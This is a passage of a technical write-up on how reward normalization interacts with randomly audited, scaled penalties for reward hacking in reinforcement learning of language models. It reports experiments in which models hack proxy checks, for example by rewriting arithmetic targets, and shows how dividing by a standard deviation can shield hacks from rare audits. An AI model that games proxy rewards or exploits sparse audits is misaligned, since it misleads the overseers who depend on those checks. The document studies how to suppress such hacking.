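| Decay | Hacks rise from 1% to 10% | Hacks fall from 10% to 1% | Audit rate rises from 0.01 to 0.05 | Spikes in the window at 10% hacks | Spikes in the window at 1% hacks |
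|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 36 | 28 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 155 | 374 | 297 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.998 | 777 | 1,877 | 1,492 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,555 | 3,756 | 2,985 | 200 | 20 |

With a decay of 0.9, the estimate adjusts to a change in hacking within a few dozen batches, but with two spikes in the window it mostly reflects which outputs happened to be audited. With a decay of 0.998, the estimate is steady while a tenth of the outputs are hacks, but the scale needs nearly 1,900 batches to settle after hacking falls to 1%. Van Hasselt and colleagues recommend a constant decay rather than a cumulative average when the data change over time. This avoids the worst lags but doesn't settle which decay to use.

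With larger batches, the lag spans fewer batches but the same number of outputs, because the estimate needs the same number of spikes however the outputs are grouped. The runs of Li and colleagues last 40 steps of 256 responses, about 10,000 outputs. At an audit rate of 0.01 and 10% hacks, such a run would produce about ten spikes in total, too few to estimate the variance to better than about 30% with any window. In the most successful runs, hacking disappeared within about ten steps.

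### The Kalman filter in K-Score

*K-Score* addresses this trade-off for the mean. It treats the average return as a hidden quantity that drifts at random, with variance Q per step, and each observed return as that quantity plus noise of variance R. The filter keeps an estimate x of the mean and a variance P for the error of that estimate. For each new return G it computes

```
P    = P + Q
gain = P / (P + R)
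x    = x + gain * (G - x)
P    = (1 - gain) * P
out  = (G - x) / sqrt(P + small constant)
```

The larger Q is, the more the estimate follows recent returns instead of averaging over a long stretch. Choosing the ratio of Q to R therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing the decay. The filter's advantage is that its gain starts high and settles as the uncertainty falls.

The method divides by the uncertainty of the mean rather than the spread of the rewards. With fixed Q and R, the updates to P don't use G, so P converges to a constant whatever the rewards are. The divisor doesn't respond to reward spikes or hacking, so a spike can't inflate it and it can't lag behind hacking. For audited rewards, it works like a fixed scale and keeps the average incentive pointing the right way. A second version of the method updates R from recent squared errors, so its divisor does depend on the rewards.

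The experiments measure how many episodes an agent needs to reach a target score on two simulated control tasks. With PPO, the agent needed 77 episodes on CartPole and 750 on LunarLander when using the filter, compared with 306 and 991 when using normalization by a running mean and standard deviation. Training stopped when the agent reached the target, so the results measure speed, not final performance. The fixed-noise version also used Q and R values chosen by grid search for each algorithm and task, which may account for part of its lead.

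On CartPole with R fixed at 1, Q values of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 gave 75, 71 and 69 episodes, while 0.1 gave 170 and 1 gave 98. The paper concludes that small values help because they prevent overreaction to noisy returns, but that values that are too small may make adaptation too slow when rewards change a lot. The drop from 170 to 98 episodes does not fit a smooth trend, which suggests considerable noise between runs.

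Neither task includes audits or rare scaled penalties. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, and LunarLander's rewards, though sparse and variable, are very different from a penalty of −199 once in a thousand outputs. At Q = 0.01 and R = 1, the best setting in the test, the filter's gain settles at 0.095, so one such penalty would lower the estimated mean by about 19. If the filter processed outputs one at a time, the next output would get a normalized reward about 56 higher, whatever its content. These offsets cancel on average, because the next output does not depend on the penalty before it, but they add a lot of noise to each update.

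## What happens to the other reward signals

So far, the example has had only the proxy reward and its audit correction, but rewards for language models usually have more parts. In their list of common reward designs, Liu, Liu and colleagues, who wrote *Tricks or Traps?*, include length penalties and bonuses for formatting such as boxed answers. Many recipes also subtract the KL penalty for drifting from the original, or reference, model. With f for a format bonus, ℓ for a length penalty and d for the drift penalty, the training reward is

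r = w + f − ℓ − d + m(g − w)/p

A normalizer that acts on r divides all five terms by one scale, and nearly all of that scale comes from the audit term.

### One divisor for every term

Suppose half of the 100 outputs earn a format bonus of 0.1, hacks and honest outputs alike. The bonus adds only 0.0025 to the variance, so the scales stay almost as they were:

| | Batch without a spike | Batch with one spike | Steady running scale |
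|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.30 | 19.8 | 6.30 |
| Proxy gap of 1 after division | 3.33 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Format bonus of 0.1, added before division | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Format bonus of 0.1, added after division | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bonus added after division, relative to the proxy gap | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.63 |

A bonus added before the division is always a tenth of the proxy gap, but its absolute size changes. In a batch with a spike, the update contains almost no information about formatting, length or drift, because the caught hack accounts for 99% of the squared whitened advantages. Under the steady running scale, every batch contains a formatting signal, but it is 21 times weaker than before the audits began.

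Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, write each reward as its mean plus its standard deviation times a standardized score. This shows that, in general, a normalized sum weights each score by that reward's standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviations are about 0.05 for the format bonus, 0.30 for the proxy and 6.32 for the audit term. The paper's measure of balance is 1 when all terms have equal weight and 1/n when one of n terms has all the weight. For these three terms it is 0.37, close to the minimum of 0.33.

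The measure is based on the goal of giving rewards equal weight. This suits several ordinary rewards but not a scaled audit reward, because the scaling that makes it correct on average also gives it a large standard deviation.

Ordinary rewards can reduce each other's effect in the same way. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a group of four outputs and three rewards, in which the third reward supplies 91.1% of the sum under the square root. Without it, the scale would be 0.83 instead of 3.94, so the third reward reduces the effect of the other two by a factor of about 4.7. Hu and colleagues also point out that the whole group shares the same divisor, so it changes the strength of the group's update but not the rewards' relative weights.

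### Terms added after the normalizer

Terms added after the division, or placed directly in the training loss, stay the same size regardless of the audit results. They are therefore 66 times larger relative to the proxy reward in a batch with a spike than in a batch without one. In a batch with a spike, a format bonus of 0.1 added after the division counts twice as much as passing the proxy check, although its coefficient is a tenth of the proxy reward.

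The drift penalty is the most important case because algorithms apply it at different points. OpenAI's 2019 code subtracts it from each token's reward before whitening. *Tricks or Traps?* describes GRPO as adding it to the loss instead. The same coefficient therefore has a different effect in each algorithm, and in GRPO the penalty's effective strength depends on the audits.

A standard result for penalties of this kind shows how much this matters. If training maximizes the average reward minus β times the drift from the reference model, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of an output by exp(reward/β), up to a common factor. Take β = 1, a reference model that hacks 10% of the time and an average audited penalty of −1 for a hack, and hold the scale fixed:

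- With the drift penalty in the loss and a scale of 0.30, the hack's normalized penalty is −3.33, and the best policy hacks 0.4% of the time.
- With the drift penalty in the loss and a scale of 6.30, the normalized penalty is −0.16, and the best policy hacks 8.7% of the time.
- With the drift penalty inside the normalizer, the division cancels out, and the best policy hacks 3.9% of the time at either scale.

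In the second case the audits are unbiased and the incentive has the right sign, but training would stop with most of the hacking remaining. Reducing β by a factor of 21 would restore the balance, but only until the running scale changes again. If hacking rises from 1% to 10% of outputs, the scale rises from 2.0 to 6.3, and a penalty in the loss becomes about three times as strong relative to everything that is normalized.

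The same effect appears at moderate audit rates. In the group of eight from Li and colleagues, with four hacks, four failures and an audit rate of 28%, catching one hack raises the group's standard deviation from 0.53 to 2.38. A drift penalty in the loss would weigh 4.4 times as much relative to the proxy as in a group where the audits caught no hacks.

### Why normalizing the advantages again does not help

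Whitening the advantages after normalizing the rewards restores the overall size of the update, but it multiplies all the terms by the same factor, so it doesn't correct any ratios between them that the earlier steps distorted.

In a batch without a spike, under the steady running scale, the proxy gap is 0.16 and the format bonus is 0.1 if the code adds the bonus after the first division. These rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.069, so whitening increases the proxy gap to 2.3 and the bonus to 1.4. If the bonus had been inside the normalizer from the start, the whitened gap would be 3.3 and the whitened bonus 0.33. The advantages have a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so a log of their size would look healthy either way, but adding the bonus after the division makes formatting count for more than six times as much relative to the proxy.

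In a batch with a spike, the second normalization changes almost nothing, because the caught hack alone already gives the batch its normal size.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Several papers from 2026 propose giving each reward its own scale. Schaul and colleagues had earlier done something similar for game-playing agents. They trained one network to make ten value predictions, with different discounts and reward definitions, and scaled each prediction's errors separately so that the predictions interfered less with one another.

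Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, start from information that GRPO loses. Suppose the model writes two responses to a prompt, and each response can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. GRPO adds the rewards and normalizes the total, so totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all become (−0.71, +0.71). A response that satisfies both requirements gets no more credit than one that satisfies a single requirement. Their method, GDPO, has three steps:

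1. Normalize each reward separately within the group of responses to a prompt.
2. Add the normalized rewards, with weights if some matter more.
3. Normalize the sums across the whole batch, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

Before the third step, totals of (0, 1) still give (−0.71, +0.71), but totals of (0, 2) give (−1.41, +1.41). The gain in resolution is smaller than Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest. With equal weights, GDPO cannot distinguish three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, although they claim it can. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives only zeros, and GDPO does too because the two normalized lists are opposites and cancel when added.

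The experiments compare GRPO and GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and code. The mathematics runs reward a correct answer and a response of at most 4,000 tokens. AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students:

| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool-calling accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
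| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME responses over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME responses over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The largest gain, 6.3 points on AIME, brings the small model back to roughly where it started, so GDPO's main effect there was to shorten the responses without the loss of accuracy that GRPO caused. GRPO was slightly more accurate in several other comparisons. With three rewards on code, the pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO produced fewer bugs.

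In audited training, centering rewards without dividing by the standard deviation is the simplest way to keep the sign of the incentive right, but it can leave a small reward term with little influence, even when no reward spikes. When Liu, Dong and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, tool-calling accuracy was 29.3%, close to ordinary GRPO, but the share of correctly formatted responses fell to 0% on average over five runs. They attribute this to instability. Another possible reason is that the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. In groups whose responses differ only in format, division scales that small difference up to the same spread as in any other group. Without division, those groups contribute little compared with groups that differ in correctness.

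An independent comparison found less benefit from GDPO. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of four sizes on programming problems using seven rewards. The average pass rates of GRPO and GDPO over four benchmarks differed by at most 0.2 points at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7 billion. All seven rewards range from 0 to 1 before weighting, so there was less difference in scale for GDPO to remove.

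Bai and colleagues at Meituan add protection against outliers. They observe that even after GDPO normalizes each reward, one response often gets most of a group's advantage. Their method sorts the responses by reward, compresses the gaps between neighbours with a logarithm and maps the results onto a normal curve. It then removes the correlations between rewards, using a running estimate of their covariance. On a small model, the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, was 76.5 with GRPO, 78.6 with GDPO and 83.6 with the new method. The creative-writing score fell from 30.1 before training to 26.1 with GRPO, 24.0 with GDPO and 21.5 with the new method. On the much larger LongCat-Flash model, the new method beat GRPO on creative prompts by 89.0% to 82.5%, but they report no GDPO run at that scale.

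Removing correlations between rewards can do even more harm to a small term. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, prove that with two rewards weighted a > b, decorrelating them before the weighted sum gives the lighter reward a negative weight whenever their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics run where the two rewards were nearly identical, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. Normalizing the batch afterwards limited the size of the weights but left the negative sign.

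These experiments all use several ordinary rewards, and none includes a scaled audit. Their aims partly conflict with those of an audit. For example, the logarithm in Bai and colleagues' method is meant to stop a single extreme reward from dominating. If a gap of 1 equals one unit of the method's compression scale, a gap of 200 counts only 7.7 times as much as a gap of 1, far short of the factor of 99 that an audit rate of 0.01 requires. Separate scales for the proxy and the audit correction would also upset the balance between them that makes the scaled reward unbiased. Olaleye and colleagues state the underlying point for ordinary rewards: with the statistics held constant, normalizing the sum keeps the chosen weights on the raw rewards, whereas GDPO divides each weight by that reward's standard deviation for the prompt.

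### What normalization gains with rare large penalties

Rare large penalties also occur without audits, and the case for normalizing is stronger there. In *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Raut, Zhao and Moreira (2026) train a PPO agent to decide which power lines to switch off when wildfire threatens a grid. The reward at each step is minus the sum of three costs: a constant energy cost, an occasional switching cost, and a rare lost-load cost that can be orders of magnitude larger than a typical step's cost. After each simulated day, the code subtracts the day's mean reward from each reward and divides by the day's standard deviation.

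Raut and colleagues report that gradients and the critic's targets stay at a similar size however many lines fail, and that the same learning rate works on grids with 54 and 138 connection points. Sharing a learning rate would be hard without some rescaling, since a day costs the trained agent about $1,700 on the small grid and $328,000 on the large one. Standardization also makes the loss terms outside the normalizer usable. For example, the agent gets a bonus with a coefficient of 0.05 for keeping its choices varied, which would be negligible beside raw costs in the hundreds of thousands.

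Standardizing has the same drawbacks here as in audited training. With 24 hourly steps, no standardized penalty can exceed √23, or about 4.8, however much load the grid loses in that hour. Each day's standardized rewards also add up to zero, so days with and without a failed line have the same undiscounted total, and the agent learns mainly from when costs fall within the day. These drawbacks are less severe here because a failed line stays out of service for the rest of the day, so its cost can recur for hours instead of appearing as one spike. The penalties are also actual costs rather than costs multiplied by 100 to make up for missing observations.

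On the large grid, the trained agent had 0.20 line failures per day against 1.14 for the better of two fixed switching plans, at 17% lower cost. Neither plan involves learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of standardization. On the small grid, in a setting where lines became risky above 60% of capacity, the agent had a lower average cost than the better plan but more failures, 0.34 against 0.25 per day. Its costs also varied far more, with a standard deviation of $624 against $61. Minimizing average cost could reasonably produce this result, but so could a normalizer that understates rare losses.

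## What training runs with scaled audits have shown

The calculations so far predict that dividing scaled penalties by the standard deviation of a small sample protects hacks, and that omitting the division exposes training to the spikes. Two studies from October 2026 bear on these predictions. Li and colleagues trained a model on the same scaled rewards with and without the division. Wang and colleagues omitted the division and varied how rare and how large the penalties were.

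### The same rewards with and without the division

The direct comparison uses Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle in which hacks rewrite the target. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO for 40 steps, on 32 puzzles per step with eight answers each. They started from a checkpoint already trained on the proxy reward alone, and 25.4% of its outputs in the first step were hacks. The rewards are those worked out earlier. A passing answer earns 1.2 and has a 28% chance of an audit, and a caught hack gets −5.94, so a hack averages −0.8. A well-formed answer that fails earns 0.2, and a malformed one earns 0. The audit checks whether the expression uses the given numbers and reaches the original target. For measurement only, Li and colleagues also ran this check on every training output, so the hack rates are exact counts.

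The table shows five of their Countdown-Code runs, all with the same seed. Each of the last three columns covers either the whole run or its last ten steps, as marked.

| Run | Reward of a caught hack | Hacks, steps 31–40 | Correct answers, steps 31–40 | Audits, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled audits, centering | −5.94 | 0.82% | 38.71% | 1,341 |
| Scaled audits, division by the group's standard deviation | −5.94 | 19.06% | 42.54% | 1,832 |
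| Scaled audits, centering, hack worth the same as a failure on average | −2.37 | 14.73% | 36.56% | 1,660 |
| Unscaled penalty, whole groups audited at random | −0.8 | 50.12% | 40.39% | 2,368 |
| Every passing answer audited | −0.8 | 0.12% | 48.05% | 5,089 |

The last ten steps contain 2,560 outputs, so the first two rows correspond to 21 and 488 hacks. With the division added to otherwise identical rewards, hacking stayed at about a fifth of all outputs, close to where it started. The audits still had some effect, since hacking doubled in the run with the unscaled penalty. The run with the division also used 37% more audits, because the audit budget is a share of the passing answers, which include hacks.

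Ranking these two runs by proxy reward would have put them in the wrong order. With the division, 61.6% of outputs late in training passed the simple test, and almost a third of those passes were hacks. With centering but no division, 39.5% passed, and about 2% of those passes were hacks.

Li and colleagues repeated the centered run with two more seeds, and late hacking stayed below 1% in both. They did not repeat the run with the division. Their results on LeetCode, the programming task, show that seeds can differ widely when training discourages hacks only weakly. There they audited every passing answer and gave a caught hack the reward of an ordinary failure, and late hacking was 21.09%, 1.37% and 8.36% in three seeds. So the division clearly did damage in the run they report, but the 19% from that one seed is a poor guide to how much damage it usually does.

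The third row of the table shows a risk of centering. Its rewards are also unbiased, but for a target that makes a hack no worse than an honest failure, and hacking persisted at 14.73%. Removing the division preserves whatever incentive the target sets, even if that incentive is too weak.

### Why hacking stalled

Li and colleagues explain the stall with the group of four hacks and four failures that came up earlier. The push on hacks, meaning the sum of their advantages divided by the group size, averages +0.016 there with the division, against −0.468 under a full audit and +0.468 with no audit at all. Working through each possible number of catches shows where the penalty goes:

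| Hacks caught, out of four | Probability | Push on hacks, centering | Push on hacks, division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | +0.25 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.64 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −1.09 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −1.54 | −0.47 |
| Average | | −0.25 | +0.016 |

With centering, each catch lowers the push by 0.45, so the average push is −0.25, the same as in a full audit with centering. With the division, the first catch lowers the push by 0.55 and each later one by about 0.13. Groups in which the audits miss every hack keep their full positive push, and the negative push in groups with catches is too small to outweigh it.

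A push this close to zero would fit a steady hack rate, but the group is only one possible mixture. With the same rewards and a single hack in the group, the hack's average normalized advantage is +1.09 if no other answer passes, +0.19 if two correct answers also pass, almost exactly zero with three, and −0.16 with four. By this arithmetic, the division rewards hacking on hard puzzles, where few answers pass, and discourages it on easy ones. Li and colleagues do not break this run down by difficulty, so it remains a conjecture that the surviving hacks were on the hard puzzles.

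Calculations like this have predicted training outcomes fairly well. For 39 runs with various audit designs, Li and colleagues computed the push on hacks from a sample of about 1,000 prompts at the starting checkpoint. The sign of the push correctly predicted whether late hacking would end below 2% or above 10% in 33 of the runs. They recorded 16 of these predictions before the runs, and 13 of those were correct. The 39 runs did not include the scaled-audit runs in the table. Three of the six misses were among four runs with a very heavy penalty, which are also relevant here.

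### A second test in LeetCode

The paper presents the heavy penalty simply as a reward of −11.5 for a caught hack, at an audit rate of 0.4. A passing program in LeetCode earns 3.5, and elsewhere Li and colleagues aim for a hack value of −2.5. Since

3.5 + (−2.5 − 3.5)/0.4 = −11.5

the heavy penalty is what inverse-probability scaling would produce for that target. These runs kept the division by the group's standard deviation, so they repeat the combination that failed in Countdown-Code, with a different model (Qwen3-4B), groups of 16 and more frequent audits.

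When the code audited outputs independently, hacking fell below 2% by the last ten steps in one seed and ended at 13.7% in the other. Both are lower than the 19.06% in Countdown-Code, possibly because the LeetCode groups had more catches. About a quarter of outputs are hacks at the start of both experiments, and a LeetCode group averages about 1.5 catches, compared with about 0.6 for a Countdown-Code group. More catches mean fewer groups in which every hack escapes. Model, task and group size all differ between the experiments, so this comparison can only suggest the cause.

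Li and colleagues also ran the same penalty and rate with a single draw for each group, auditing either all its passing answers or none. Late hacking was 39 points higher in one seed and 32 in the other. For a group of 16 with eight hacks and two correct answers, they calculate a push of +0.033 with one draw for the whole group and −0.149 with a separate draw for each answer. These runs support the earlier point that penalties from one shared decision steady the scale no better than a single penalty.

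The starting push predicted these runs badly. It was −0.067 for independent audits and −0.002 for whole-group audits. Both are negative, so the rule predicted that hacking would disappear in all four runs, but it disappeared in only one. A normalized push that is barely negative seems to give little protection, which is a reason to distrust setups where normalization keeps the right sign but removes most of the push's size.

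### What the division bought

The only result that favoured the division was late correctness in Countdown-Code, which was 42.54% with it and 38.71% without it. This 3.8-point difference is weak evidence because it comes from one seed, and the gap between the centered scaled audits and Li and colleagues' own method, which audits the groups with the fewest passes first, ranged from 4.5 to 11.1 points over three seeds.

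There is still a plausible reason for it. In the worked group, the caught hack has a centered advantage of −5.75, while answers in a group without a catch have +0.5 or −0.5. One caught hack therefore pushes the shared parameters more than ten times as hard as an ordinary answer, in a direction that depends on its particular text. The division reduces the hack's advantage to −2.42 and increases those of ordinary answers in groups without a catch to ±0.94.

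Other runs support the idea that noise from the spikes reduces accuracy. When Li and colleagues removed the division from their method, which uses the unscaled penalty of −0.8, late correctness rose in all three seeds, by 4.5 to 11.1 points. In this task, the division seems to hurt correctness when there are no spikes and perhaps to help when there are. The run that audited every passing answer reached 48.05%, nine points above the centered scaled audits, although both are designed to give the same reward for any given output. The comparison isn't exact, because the full-audit run appears to have kept the division.

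The damage also shows on puzzles outside the training set. Models trained on centered scaled audits left 3.3% to 13.9% of their answers unfinished at the 2,048-token limit, and their accuracy was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than that of models trained with Li and colleagues' method. Letting the unfinished answers run to 4,096 tokens rescued only 9 of 1,779. Li and colleagues conclude that both the average of the correction and its randomness affect training, though they have not identified which part of the randomness does the harm.

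### Fines with a constant average

An audit rate of 0.28 produces mild spikes. At 0.02, a caught hack would receive −98.8 under the Countdown-Code rewards. Wang and colleagues tested audit rates as low as 0.02, in a setting with no clear line between hacks and honest answers. Their policy is a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers general requests. The proxy reward comes from a reward model trained on preferences, and the trusted check is the average of two larger reward models. They express both rewards in standard deviations computed on a fixed reference set of outputs collected before reinforcement learning.

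Write z_p for the proxy reward of an output, z_g for its trusted reward and e = z_p − z_g for the part of the proxy reward that the trusted check does not support. An unaudited output receives z_p. An audited one receives

R = z_g − F · max(0, e − τ)

where F is the fine and τ is a tolerance, set so that a tenth of the outputs exceeded it before reinforcement learning began. The three main conditions pair audit rates of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2 with fines of 50, 20 and 5, so that p times F is always 1.

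This differs from full inverse-probability scaling, because only the fine grows as audits become rarer, while the trusted reward replaces the proxy reward unscaled. For an output above the tolerance, the average reward is

(1 − p) z_p + p z_g − pF(e − τ) = z_g + τ − p e

which is close to the trusted reward plus a constant when p is small. Below the tolerance no fine applies, and an output keeps a share 1 − p of its unsupported reward. The average incentive is therefore nearly the same at all three rates, but the noise is not. For an output with a given excess, the variance that the random fine adds is proportional to p(1 − p)F², which is 49 at a rate of 0.02 and 4 at 0.2.

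Each run lasted 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt, and each condition had three seeds. The runs used RLOO without dividing by a standard deviation. At the start of training, a batch of 512 outputs would contain about one fined output at the lowest rate and about ten at the highest. Two models from a different family judged each final policy's answers against the starting policy's on 300 prompts.

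| Audit rate | Fine | Win rate against the starting policy | Share of the proxy gain without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | none | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| 1 (two seeds) | none | 0.757 | −0.26 |

The win rate rose by 0.039 for every tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065), and the rarest audits barely beat no audits. Becker's model instead predicts equal deterrence at all three rates, because the average fine is the same, and a policy gradient with centered rewards has the same property on average. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the extreme advantages of fined outputs, which reached −28.7 at a rate of 0.02 but only −7.5 at 0.2.

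The rarest audits halved the unsupported share of the proxy gain, from 0.41 to 0.20. The trusted reward rose only from 1.67 to 1.72 standard deviations, so the share must have fallen mainly because the policy earned less proxy reward. The fines taught the model to exploit the proxy less, as intended, but its answers improved very little.

Besides variance, the win rate may rise because more audits put more of the trusted reward directly into training, whatever the size of the fine. Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing 5% of outputs without fining any. The win rate rose by 0.014, compared with 0.043 with the fine. They take this as evidence that deterrence causes most of the gain, which seems right at an audit rate of 0.05. At 0.2 the audits supply four times as much trusted reward, and no run without fines tests how much of the gain comes from that. If the effect grew in proportion,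 it would reach 0.056, more than the whole gain of 0.048 over no audits. It probably grows more slowly, because auditing everything adds only 0.091. Most of the rise in the table comes between 0.02 and 0.05, and the step from 0.05 to 0.2 is smaller than the variation between seeds.

None of these runs divided the fines by the audit rate, so the study does not show whether dividing would work better at a rate of 0.02. It does show that leaving out the division is not enough to make rare audits work well.

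### From groups to batches and running statistics

No published run seems to have isolated the effect of batch whitening or running normalization on scaled audited rewards. The closest work scales something other than individual rewards. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model with GRPO while auditing as few as a quarter of the accepted outputs, but they add their correction to the gradient, so no penalty passes through a reward normalizer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) re-checks a random share of the answers that a rule-based verifier rejected during GRPO training with groups of eight. It uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator to estimate the verifier's error rate, not to scale the reward for each output.

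GRPO normalizes a group with the same formula that batch whitening uses on a batch, so the GRPO results show how whitening would behave on a very small batch. The effect depends on how many independent catches fall among the rewards that share a divisor. Suppose a quarter of the outputs are hacks, three eighths are correct and three eighths fail, with the Countdown-Code rewards and an audit rate of 0.28. In a group of eight with exactly this mixture, a hack's average advantage is −0.13, compared with −1.35 under a full audit. If the code whitened all 256 outputs of a step together, the batch would contain about 18 catches and the average would be −0.62, close to the −0.63 that dividing by the true scale gives. Whitening the batch would therefore probably not have reproduced the failure that Li and colleagues saw.

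Batch whitening would reinforce hacks on average at lower audit rates. At an audit rate of 0.01, with the target for a hack unchanged, the same batch of 256 contains 0.64 catches on average, and more than half of the batches contain none. A hack's average whitened advantage is then +0.32. The Countdown-Code run is therefore evidence about batch whitening with rare audits, even though whitening would have been fairly safe in that run.

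A similar caution applies to the success of centering. Li and colleagues clipped the overall gradient to a norm of 1 and used AdamW, both of which can shrink updates that contain spikes. Centering still worked, possibly because almost every batch early in training contained many catches, so clipping would have affected the batches similarly. At a rate of 0.01, most batches would have one catch or none, and clipping could shrink the updates from the few batches that contain the penalty while leaving the rest unchanged, though neither study tests this.

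Only theory links these results to running statistics. GRPO computes a new standard deviation for every group and keeps none of them, so its failure is not evidence about a scale accumulated over earlier batches. The runs of Wang and colleagues come closer, because their rewards pass through a scale that was fixed before training and that audits could not change, like a running normalizer with frozen statistics. Unsupported reward fell at an audit rate of 0.02, which fits the prediction that such a scale keeps the incentive in the right direction. The weak win rate shows the harm done by the spikes that the scale lets through.

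The Countdown-Code runs are too short to properly test adding a running normalizer. With decay 0.99 and audits switched on at the first step, the scale would rise from 0.48 to only about 1.1 in 40 steps, while the right value for the mixture above is 1.78. The 600 steps of Wang and colleagues would leave time for the scale to settle and for behaviour to change several times after that.

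## Ways to keep a stable scale without distorting audited rewards

Dividing a batch's rewards by a scale distorts them when the audits of that batch can change the scale. To avoid this, training code can leave out the division, fix the scale before drawing the audits, add the audit correction after the division, or use an audit method that doesn't need very large rewards. Each option leaves noise in the updates, adds some bias, or requires more checking. The example is again the batch of 100 outputs with ten hacks and an audit rate of 0.01, where a caught hack receives a reward of −199.

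### Centering without dividing

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. A hack's advantage then averages −0.9 and an honest output's averages +0.1, as under full auditing. Because centering is linear, it also preserves the ratios between reward terms, so a format bonus worth a tenth of the proxy reward stays worth a tenth. A constant multiplier chosen in advance can set the step size.

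The cost is that spikes reach the update at full size. With k caught hacks in a batch, the centered advantages of the ten hacks add up to 9 − 180k. This sum averages −9, but its standard deviation is 57. Its average over many batches lies two standard deviations below zero only after about 158 batches, in which the audits catch about 16 hacks. For an audit rate p the number of batches is

1.6 (1 − p)/p

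which is 14 at a rate of 0.1. The policy doesn't stand still in the meantime, so it drifts toward hacking in most batches and jumps back when a spike arrives. Gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers also react to these jumps, and may shrink the steps that carry the penalty.

Leaving out the division does not seem to lower accuracy. Li and colleagues' own method, which has no spikes, improved when they removed the division, and the improvement carried over to held-out problems. In two seeds of the arithmetic puzzle, the models trained without the division solved 54.6% and 54.2% of these problems, about two points more than with it. They beat the models trained on centered scaled audits with the same seeds by 14.0 and 9.4 points. However, the models without the division wrote longer answers, and 18.7% of one model's held-out answers had no usable result, nearly all because they hit the length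 limit.

### A scale from the proxy rewards alone

The proxy rewards of a batch are known before the code draws any audits. Their mean in the example is 0.1 and their standard deviation 0.30. The code can apply these two numbers to the audited rewards:

- An uncaught hack gets (1 − 0.1)/0.30 = +3.0.
- An honest output gets (0 − 0.1)/0.30 = −0.33.
- A caught hack gets (−199 − 0.1)/0.30 = −664.
- The average hack gets (−1 − 0.1)/0.30 = −3.67.

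Because audit results can't change the divisor, the average hack scores 3.33 below an honest output, which is the correct sign, unlike under batch whitening. Keeping audit results out of the divisor also keeps the drift penalty and any other term outside the normalizer at a steady strength relative to the proxy.

However, the proxy's own spread can collapse. If a share a of outputs passes a 0-or-1 check, the standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)), which goes to zero as a policy learns to hack and a approaches 1. In the digit task of Moya and colleagues, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers after ordinary training, which would give a scale of 0.077. A caught hack with a raw reward of −199 would then become about −2,590. The problem is worse in small groups. If all eight answers in a group of the arithmetic puzzle pass, the proxy standard deviation is zero, leaving only the small constant in the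 denominator. With the constant of 0.0001 that Li and colleagues use, a caught hack would get about −71,000.

Setting a minimum scale prevents this, and so does computing the scale on a reference set collected before training and then freezing it. Wang and colleagues, who tested the fines described earlier, normalized their proxy with a frozen scale. A frozen scale can't adjust if the reward's size changes during the run, but a 0-or-1 proxy has a fixed size. For such a proxy, the frozen scale is a constant multiplier like the one that centering allows.

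### A scale from earlier batches

Once it has settled, a running scale computed before the current batch's audits gives a hack an average reward of −0.16 and a caught hack a reward of −31.6. Its weaknesses are that the first spike becomes −663 and that the scale responds slowly to changes in hacking and in the audit rate.

A scale predicted from the variance formula eases both. In the example, the formula needs only the audit rate, which the code knows, and the share of hacks, which it can estimate by counting:

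```
caught = 1, audits = 10        (starting guess: 10% hacks)
for each batch:
    h     = caught / audits
    scale = sqrt(h * (4/p - 3) - h^2)
    draw the audits and compute the scaled rewards
    out   = rewards / scale
    add this batch's audits and caught hacks to the counts
```

The scale is 6.30 from the first batch on. If the guess is wrong and only 1% of outputs are hacks, there is a 37% chance that 100 batches pass without a caught hack. The scale would then be 1.90, close to the correct 2.0, and the next caught hack would get a scaled reward of about −105. With a running standard deviation computed only from proxy rewards, the scale would be near 0.10 and the same hack would get about −2,000. A change in the audit rate changes the scale immediately because p appears in the formula.

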